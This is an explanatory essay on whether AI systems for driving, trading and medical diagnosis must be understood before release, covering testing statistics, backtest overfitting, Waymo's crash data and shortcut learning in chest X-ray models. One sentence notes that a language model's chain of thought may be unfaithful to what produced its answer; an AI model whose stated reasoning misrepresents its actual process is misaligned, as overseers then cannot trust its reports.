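# Understanding how AI systems reach their conclusions before they drive, trade or diagnose

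## What does it mean to understand a model's reasoning, and who would have to?

In artificial intelligence, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label or a number. Engineers can measure how often the output is right, but tracing how the model produces it is much harder, and nobody can yet do so in full for the most capable kinds of model. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether someone should trace this process before a model drives a car, trades in a market or diagnoses a patient, or whether thorough testing is enough. Both sides call the process the model's reasoning, but the term does not imply that the model thinks.

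### Three systems and the harm they can do

An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, within stated conditions such as certain roads, speeds or weather. It takes in camera images, usually with radar or laser readings, a map and the car's own speed and position, and it puts out steering, braking and acceleration commands many times a second. An error can kill a passenger or a pedestrian before anybody has time to read an explanation. Some developers build the system in separate stages that detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path, and engineers can inspect what passes between them. An end-to-end driving model is a single trained model that turns sensor input into driving decisions, so engineers have fewer intermediate outputs to inspect.

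A trading algorithm takes in prices, the queue of outstanding orders and sometimes news or company accounts, and sends orders to buy, sell or cancel. The firm that runs it is normally the first to lose money from a fault, but a burst of mistaken orders can also move prices for everyone else in the market. Developers commonly backtest a strategy, which means testing it on past market data, but those data come from a market in which the new algorithm was not trading.

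Diagnostic models take in images, laboratory results or patient records and produce a label, a probability of disease or a draft report. One example is MAIRA-2, which writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. It can take in a frontal film, a side view, an earlier film with its report and the reason for the examination. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's internal workings. Errors by diagnostic models leave disease untreated or send healthy people for further tests, and either harm may go unnoticed for months.

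Programmers can write rules for jobs like these, and each rule, such as an instruction to sell when a price falls below a set figure, has an author who had a reason for it. To make a trained model, engineers write a learning procedure instead of the rules themselves, and the procedure adjusts the model's numerical settings, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples they supply. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines, but that anyone's understanding of the trained network is far shallower. The network is hard to understand even for someone who has the file and can compute every number in it. The part of MAIRA-2 that writes the text, for example, has seven billion parameters, and no engineer assigned a meaning to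 any of them.

### Interpretability and explainability

Institutions disagree about what to call the missing understanding. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings, and explainability as the extent to which somebody can explain the model's output to a person. Interpretability concerns how the model arrived at an output, and explainability concerns why it produced that one. The paper treats both as matters of degree, so a supervisor may fairly conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent".

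They also note correctly, in a footnote, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes the opposite view. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk management framework published in January 2023, uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why. A supplier who promises a bank an explainable system may therefore mean the word in either sense, and it is worth asking which.

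Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a refused borrower who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. That is useful to the borrower but provides little information about the next applicant. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs.

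An inherently interpretable model is one whose calculation people can read, such as a short decision tree or a sum of one-variable curves. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example with three rules for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A reader can apply these rules by hand. A decision tree with a thousand branches would be too long to understand, because people can keep only about seven items in mind at once.

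A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. People usually rely instead on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. Such an explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, but it may not be. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions from race, because race correlates with both, but anyone who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first uses race. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers, may also be unfaithful, even when it is fluent and sensible.

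### Four levels of understanding

Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads a chest X-ray and reports whether the patient has fluid around the lung (a pleural effusion). People can understand such a model at four levels of depth.

At level one, they know the model's error rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test patients have an effusion, and the model finds 90 of them but raises 45 false alarms among the other 900. It catches 90% of effusions and wrongly flags 5% of patients without one. These rates hold for patients and machines like those in the test, so NIST asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use and for evidence that the model stays accurate beyond its training conditions. External validation, which means testing on data from places or periods that played no part in building the model, provides some of that evidence. It guards against distribution shift, a difference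 between the data used to build the model and the data it meets in use.

Level two is knowing which inputs change the output. Hospital staff usually X-ray patients in bed if they are too ill to stand, with the beam passing from front to back. For patients who can stand, the beam passes from back to front. Suppose that 90 of the 100 patients with an effusion had their film taken in bed, as did 45 of the 900 without one. A model that ignored the lungs and flagged every bed film would flag the same 90% of patients with an effusion and 5% of those without. It would be using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no reliable link to the thing being judged. At a hospital that films everybody in bed, it would flag every patient.

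An experiment can distinguish the two models even though an error rate cannot. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained effusion classifiers at ten strengths of association between the view and the disease. For every test film, they generated one version with the view changed and a control version with a random alteration, then compared the classifier's predictions on all three. The comparison revealed reliance on the view that accuracy measures had missed. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a free tool that adds a disease finding to a real film, so that a tester can see whether the score for another disease changes. Tests of this kind are limited because somebody must suspect a shortcut before they can edit it.

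Level three is knowing the internal steps. Bouzid and colleagues attempted part of this with MAIRA-2. They recorded the numbers passing through a middle layer of the model and trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses those numbers as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature matches one idea a radiologist would recognise. A general language model then described each feature from examples, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted whether the feature would be active on new examples. Of 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75 out of 1, including features for chest tubes and calcified arteries. About 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Some of the low scores may be due to the language model that wrote the descriptions, which worked from text without seeing the films.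 Even a complete list of features would not show how the model combines them into a report.

At level four, people can predict where the model will fail. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tests such predictions. The researchers edited chest X-rays to look as if they came from a different scanner, measured how the classifiers' performance changed, and then checked the classifiers on real films from that scanner. The direction of change on the edited films matched that on the real films for every combination of model and scanner, including a case in which performance rose and conventional image distortions failed to show it. The method was less dependable for differences in patients' sex. It got the direction right in 83% of combinations, and no method agreed consistently with the real results for female patients.

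The levels do not always build on one another. The scanner forecasts came from editing inputs and did not require tracing any internal steps. Even a full wiring diagram of a model might not let anyone predict how it would behave at a new hospital.

### Who needs which level

Developers need to know which inputs change the output, because they have to repair the model. If the cause is one they did not suspect, they may also need to know the internal steps, but they can sometimes repair a model without them. In the effusion experiment, adding edited films to the training data made the classifier rely less on the view without making it worse at separating sick from healthy patients. The researchers repeated the check with a different image generator to make sure the result did not depend on the one used in training. Developers are also the main users of explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning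 in Deployment* (2019) reports from interviews that engineers and data scientists, checking models before release, used explanations of single outputs far more than end users did. The interviews predate today's language models.

Auditors try to disprove the developer's claims. In a bank, this work is part of model risk management, which covers how the bank builds, independently tests, monitors and limits its models. In safety engineering, auditors often challenge a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An auditor who knows only the error rates can do little more than confirm the developer's figures. To challenge the argument, the auditor needs to know which inputs matter and make testable predictions of failure. Access is a practical obstacle. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial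 Conduct Authority in which half the firms reported that they only partly understood the AI they used, because another company had supplied it.

Regulators most need a sound forecast of failure. At a March 2025 workshop held by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), delegates warned that regulators who lack insight into how an algorithm works are less able to predict failures and protect patients. But a regulator has little need to trace the internal steps personally if someone independent has tested the forecast. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a record of the discussion rather than official policy, recommends global explanations for regulators and local ones for clinicians. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make a similar division for finance. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that the formality regulators and auditors require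 can conflict with the simplicity end users want, so one document is unlikely to serve everyone.

Users' needs vary the most. A clinician needs to know whether the model fails on patients like the one being treated. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on AI systems that prescribe drugs, reports a survey in which clinicians treated features such as a usable signal of the system's uncertainty about each decision as a precondition for deployment. Patients mostly want a plain account of how the decision about them was made. Participants in the MHRA workshop also heard that too much detail can lower a user's confidence and too little can produce blind trust. A passenger in a driverless car can't act on an explanation of why it braked, and depends entirely on other people having understood the system well enough. A trader is somewhere in between, and most needs to know when to switch the algorithm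 off.

### The argument for the requirement

The case for demanding understanding before release rests on four premises:

1. Tests cover only part of what a system will meet in use.
2. A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason.
3. Knowing the reason reveals where the model will fail.
4. People can learn the reason before release.

If all four premises hold, developers and auditors who skip the inquiry are leaving avoidable failures for the public to find. The first premise alone would justify only more testing. The second explains why more testing of the same kind may not help, since a shortcut that holds throughout one hospital's films will survive any number of tests on those films. The argument depends most on the third, which turns a fact about the model into a prediction about the world. An explanation that predicts nothing does not support this premise. *Scientific Explanations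 in Health Sciences* (2026) summarises the position of Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, who ask that explanations in medicine be testable, falsifiable and tied to causal hypotheses. The fourth premise is a claim about present methods, and the MAIRA-2 figures suggest that it should not be assumed to hold for large models. It does not require complete knowledge, however. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations let developers discard a clinically implausible model before it reaches a trial. Requiring the inquiry also reduces accuracy and causes delay, and the four premises do not establish whether its benefits justify those losses.

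### The case for validation alone

The rival position is that rigorous validation is enough and that demanding explanations can do harm. Its best-known advocate in medicine is the philosopher Alex London. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* reports his view that medicine often succeeds without robust causal models by relying on associations that have passed empirical tests, and that insisting on explanations may lower performance and delay systems that would help patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anybody knew how it relieved pain. Plausible explanations have also misled surgeons, who long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent a cancer's return, which clinical trials showed was false. On this view, an explanation is itself a hypothesis, and a hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate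 black box will miss patients it could have treated.

Serious people on this side would require more than one good score before releasing a model. They would have it validated externally at varied sites and tested in a forward-looking trial against current practice, confine it to the task it had passed, and monitor it afterwards. Driving already works somewhat like this. *The Clinician's Veto* argues for more, but acknowledges that regulators of autonomous driving have emphasised constrained deployment, event recording and incident reporting over an account of each decision. Validators can also add an independent cross-check, which compares a system's output with that of a separately built system. Delegates at the MHRA workshop asked what happens if both systems are wrong. The danger is that their errors are correlated, meaning that both make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance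 would produce.

So people who favor validation can accept the first two premises and still dispute the conclusion. Wider testing and narrower permissions leave fewer untested situations in which the system can act, and relying on a wrong reason does no harm in cases where it happens to give the right answer. They doubt the third premise because an explanation of the model's reasoning may be mistaken, and the fourth because nobody can yet interpret the largest models.

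The comparison with drugs is the weak point. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, quotes the objection that a drug's effect in a trial is often assumed to hold in ordinary practice, whereas distribution shift can badly damage a model's performance at another hospital in the same city. Cinà and colleagues want both validation and explanation rather than a choice between them. They add that trials are slow, expensive and often unrepresentative, which is a reason to be selective about which black-box models enter them.

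The remaining, narrower disagreement is over whether an explanation provides information about untested conditions that spending the same money on more tests would not. A developer who has found that the effusion model responds to whether an X-ray was taken in bed can identify a hospital where it will fail before anyone installs it there. Advocates of validation reply that the test set should have included such a hospital from the start, but someone would still have had to think of including it.

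## Why might good test results not be enough?

A test covers a sample of cases, and developers use the results to infer how the system will handle the rest. A modest sample is enough to measure common errors. The effusion model described earlier found 90 of 100 cases, so we can be 95% confident that its true detection rate is between about 82% and 95%, and testing another few hundred patients would narrow that range. Rare failures are much harder to measure because a tester may finish the whole programme without seeing one.

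### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, independently from one case to the next. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

A model that makes no mistakes in n independent tests could still have a failure rate of about 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit: if the true rate were that high, a clean record of this length would turn up only one time in twenty. The limit comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A model that makes no mistakes on 1,000 films could therefore have an error rate of 0.3%, and a hospital group that reads a million films a year would then get 3,000 of them wrong.

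The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble future ones, that the system stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure. The numbers are daunting even with these generous assumptions.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research institute RAND, applied the formula to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death before anyone could claim with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

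The current US rate hardly changes the answer. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts last year's rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require about 272 million miles of driving. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02. That rate would require 294 million miles, although the first half of a year is usually less deadly than the second. As human drivers improve, a driverless fleet has to cover more miles to show that it matches them.

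At the 2025 rate, one death during the test raises the required distance from 272 million miles to about 431 million, and two deaths raise it to about 572 million.

Even then, the developer has shown only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring its death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because the random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count. The fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths before the margin of error, at 95% confidence, fell to a fifth of the total. Kalra and Paddock estimate that this would take 8.8 billion miles for a fleet as safe as human drivers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer would take 11 billion miles, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

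Police reports recorded 77 injuries for every 100 million miles, so by the same calculation only 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. Test driving can therefore provide good evidence about injuries long before it provides useful evidence about deaths.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The n in 3/n counts trials of one system, so miles driven before a software update are evidence about the old version. Suppose a company releases an update every 20 million miles. If nobody dies in the miles driven on the current release, those miles alone give an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million, nearly 14 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock gave this as one reason their own totals were optimistic, because developers will improve the cars during a test that lasts years and will then need more miles.

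To also count the miles driven before an update, a developer needs some reason to believe that the update introduced no new way to fail. With hand-written code, an engineer can sometimes show that a change affects only the parking routine. Retraining a model may change millions of parameters at once, and nobody can tell from the parameters which behaviour has stayed the same. Developers can rerun old scenarios on the new version, which works well for catching known faults that have returned but poorly for finding unknown ones. The case for counting the earlier miles therefore depends partly on understanding what changed.

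In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined a more extreme version of the problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered software such as an airliner's flight controls, for which the aviation industry's target was about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years.

In Bayesian statistics, an investigator starts with a belief about a system's failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. If the investigator starts with no strong belief, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a chance of about t/(t + s) of running another s hours without failure. A system with a thousand failure-free hours therefore has about a 50% chance of getting through the next thousand without failure, and about a 0.1% chance of getting through the next million.

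An investigator can do better only by starting with a stronger belief that the system is reliable, based on how engineers built it, what they have proved about the design and how similar products have performed. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that such evidence helps, but not nearly enough to establish a failure rate of one in a billion. This is a problem for both sides of the present dispute, because testing cannot establish reliability of that order and neither can understanding as it stands. Engineers now know much less about a large trained network than the design evidence already found inadequate would tell them about conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini advised caution about giving software a job that requires reliability nobody can demonstrate.

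### Equal scores, different models

A radiology model can be useful even with an error rate of 5%, and a few hundred test films are enough to measure a rate that high. But the measured rate may not hold if future films differ from the test films.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper by Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues, most of them at Google, describes how models with equally good test scores can differ in other ways. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many different models that all do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently elsewhere, but the data and the score give the developer no basis for choosing between them.

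The cause can be as trivial as a random seed, the number that determines a model's initial parameter values and the order of its training examples, both of which are usually random. Engineers have no reason to prefer one seed to another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, changing only the seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged about 76% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so the usual test barely distinguished them. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. Two random copies would typically differ by nearly three points on these images.

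The fall in the average is ordinary distribution shift, and anyone who tested on pixelated images would have seen it. The wider spread is more troubling, because a developer who picks one of the 50 models is also unknowingly picking how it will respond to conditions the standard test left out. The researchers found the same pattern in medical models that grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models' scores were close on the types of camera used in training and further apart on a new type. One reason models with equal scores can differ is that some rely on a shortcut, like the reliance on bed films in the effusion example.

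D'Amour and colleagues discovered all this by testing, and they recommended more tests, designed around the conditions that matter in each application. But their work undermines the practice of releasing whichever model scores well on held-out data from the usual source. To choose well among the candidates, a developer needs either a test under changed conditions or evidence about which inputs each model uses.

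### The best of many backtests

In trading, the number of attempts matters as much as the amount of data. Investors commonly judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe asset, such as Treasury bills, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. It is usually stated per year. A strategy that beats Treasury bills by an average of ten percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of ten points, has a ratio of 1, which would please many fund managers.

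*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, a 2014 paper by David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Marcos López de Prado and Qiji Jim Zhu, shows how easily backtest overfitting can give a worthless trading strategy good test results. Backtest overfitting means trying variants of a strategy on the same past data until one fits chance patterns in the data.

A strategy with no merit has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but chance can still give it a good or bad run. Over y years, its measured ratio varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, which shrinks over time for the same reason that the average of many coin tosses varies less than a single toss. Over five years, the standard deviation is about 0.45. A measured ratio of 1 is then about 2.24 standard deviations above zero, and a single worthless strategy has only a 1.3% chance of reaching it.

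Now let a researcher try N such strategies, independent of one another, and keep the best. The expected score of the winner, in standard deviations, is approximately

(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))

where Z(q) is the point below which a fraction q of a normal bell curve lies, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. With N = 45, this is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or 2.24. Multiplying by 0.45 gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.0. So after 45 attempts on five years of data, the researcher should expect to hold a strategy that looks good and is worth nothing.

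A computer can try a thousand variants in an afternoon, far more than 45, and the same formula then gives an expected best ratio of about 1.46. Keeping that ratio down to 1 would take more than ten years of data. Variants of one idea tend to resemble each other, so a thousand of them count as fewer than a thousand independent attempts, but the number of independent attempts still soon passes 45. Bailey and colleagues also demonstrated the effect on an invented price series that moved at random. They obtained an apparent Sharpe ratio of 1.27 by adjusting the day of the month on which a rule traded, how long it held its position and when it cut its losses.

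A trading strategy's test results can mislead an investor even when the prices are genuine and the sums correct, if nobody mentions the losing attempts. An honest count of those attempts would do much to fix this, and it requires no understanding of how the winning strategy works. An economic reason for the strategy also helps, provided that the researcher wrote it down before the search and used it to limit what to try. A reason supplied afterwards is worth very little, since an inventive person can find one for almost any pattern. A self-driving car company has the same problem if it keeps adjusting its software until it passes a fixed set of simulated scenarios.

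### Waymo's record

However, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the best safety record that any driverless fleet has published. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

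| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance plainly does not explain the reductions in crashes. The counts in the table follow from the reductions and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals above come from a standard calculation on the counts that treats the human crash rate as exact, which makes little difference because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

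Bias in the comparison is a more serious worry. Human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The company doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably understates its cars' advantage. It also weights the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes, but it can't adjust for the time of day. Its cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. That can't explain the airbag result, because the airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard.

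Other people have checked parts of Waymo's safety evidence. Peer reviewers examined the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied that method to nearly five times as many miles, and anyone can download the underlying counts from the company. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles.

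The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with the government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, and compared the rest with human crashes in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes. If chance were the only source of error, the true reduction would likely be between roughly 59% and 75%.

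The injury result is very close to Waymo's own, but the results for individual cities differ more. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo later reported 90% and 84% fewer injury crashes in those cities. The two studies cover different kinds of crash and different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but the figure for any one city is less reliable than the total. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies do not disclose theirs, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

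This is strong evidence that the cars have injured far fewer people than human drivers would have over the same miles, and gathering it did not require tracing any decision inside the software. Anyone who argues that developers must understand a system before the public can benefit from it has to account for this evidence.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for them because it hasn't driven enough miles to expect a statistically significant result. At the 2025 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, so even if there were none, the 3/n upper bound would be about the same as the national rate. That rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets, and none of its current cities gets much snow.

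Waymo's totals also combine different software releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Researchers have long done the same when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is a fair way to estimate the programme's overall effect, but it could hide a bad update. If one release had driven 5 million of the miles and had injury crashes at the human rate, there would have been about 16 more injury crashes, but the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

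A record like this also comes too late to settle whether the cars should have started carrying passengers, because only a working service drives hundreds of millions of miles. Test miles with a trained operator behind the wheel are a poor substitute, because the operator takes over when a failure looks likely, and engineers then have to estimate what the car would have done. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road. Waymo calls its crash data a retrospective check. It decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using a safety case that draws on an account of the system, the test methods and the results.

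A company can still limit how much it risks on that decision. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, which could work because their injury figures suggest that a few million miles are enough to show whether a fleet injures people more often than human drivers do. A company can therefore learn a good deal from a small service before expanding it, though during that time only the safety case protects the people who share the road with the cars. If the cars really are safer, holding them back until the evidence is complete would also lead to avoidable deaths.

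## What has looking inside diagnostic models revealed?

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best in tests, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on real patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why, and the case is still a clear example of a model that scores well despite a dangerous fault.

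### The asthma rule

The researchers compared models by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a model would give a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors, reached 0.77.

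Another program in the project expressed its results as rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read it. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a later talk, Caruana recalls that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule, and they thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma such a serious risk that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was good enough to bring their death rate below average.

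The rule therefore fitted the records but was wrong for deciding which patients to send home. A model that followed it would have advised sending asthmatic patients home, without the care that had kept such patients alive. Testing on held-back records could not reveal the problem, because the patients in those records had received the same care. If anything, learning the rule improved a model's score.

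The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule because they were trained on the same data, but nobody found it by looking inside them. The researchers knew several ways to remove the rule, such as retraining without the information about asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then treat pregnancy as a sign of low risk. The researchers used the logistic regression instead. It had the same asthma fault, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to positive or zero.

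Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible kind of readable model and the records of 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each. The model has a curve or value for each fact and a chart for each of ten pairs of facts, and it adds up the values to score a patient's risk. Asthma again lowered the score. An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score.

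The researchers found other suspicious patterns in the model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, perhaps because people with these conditions receive earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers wanted someone to investigate before editing either term. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, a range in which the dataset contained no values. The people who compiled the dataset had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. A hospital that entered the real rates would have been using a part of the curve that no data supported.

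The readable model was no less accurate than the alternatives in this comparison. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a common type of black-box model. But the approach relies on records with an entry for asthma. An X-ray has only pixels, none of which has a medical meaning on its own that a doctor could check.

### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

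Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

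External testing gave the first warning, and a closer look at the internal result explained it. When the researchers scored the two hospitals separately, the same model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, both lower than its score on the two combined. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of films at Mount Sinai but only 1.2% at NIH, so a model that could tell the hospitals apart could do well on the combined films without being very good at recognising pneumonia.

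Suppose two hospitals send 1,000 patients each, of whom 340 at the first and 10 at the second have pneumonia. A model that only identifies the hospital flags everyone at the first and nobody at the second. It catches 340 of the 350 cases, or 97%, and clears 990 of the 1,650 healthy patients, or 60%. Its AUC is about 0.79, because in most possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick one is from the first hospital and the healthy one is from the second.

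But the model is useless to doctors at either hospital. It flags all 660 healthy patients at the first, along with the sick ones, and misses all ten cases at the second. Within each hospital its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

Zech and colleagues ranked the films in their own data by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of a film to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

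None of this proves that the pneumonia model used the cues available to it. The best evidence that it did comes from an experiment in which researchers assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the resulting model scored 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on new films from the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The rise is well beyond chance, but the fall is less certain because the Indiana films included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

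The problem can occur even with data from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department stored its films with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

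### COVID-19 detectors and the marks on the film

During the first year of the pandemic, many researchers announced models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. With little choice of data, most took positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

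DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way. Their 408 positive films came from a public collection of images from journal articles and websites, and their 112,120 negative films came from NIH. As in the pneumonia study, the fault first showed up in external testing. DeGrave and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.992 on new films from the original sources and 0.76 on films from Spain. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over chance on the Spanish films.

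Models trained on the Spanish films did no better, though the researchers had expected these films to make better training data because the positive and negative ones came from the same region. The models' scores fell from 0.995 on Spanish films to 0.70 on the others. Simpler models had the same problem, as did the original models when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

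The team then looked for the specific shortcuts, starting with saliency maps. These highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, although researchers disagree about how far to trust them. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted left-right markers, the corners of the film or the diaphragm. The team also trained a generative network to redraw negative films so that they resembled positive ones. The network changed the lungs, which suggests there were real signs of disease to learn from, but it also changed the markers and the borders.

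To check these clues, the researchers edited the films. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between a positive film and a negative one. The model's estimate of the chance that the negative film showed COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the estimate much less. The estimate for the positive film fell but stayed above 98%, so the marker strongly affected the model's estimates but was not the only influence.

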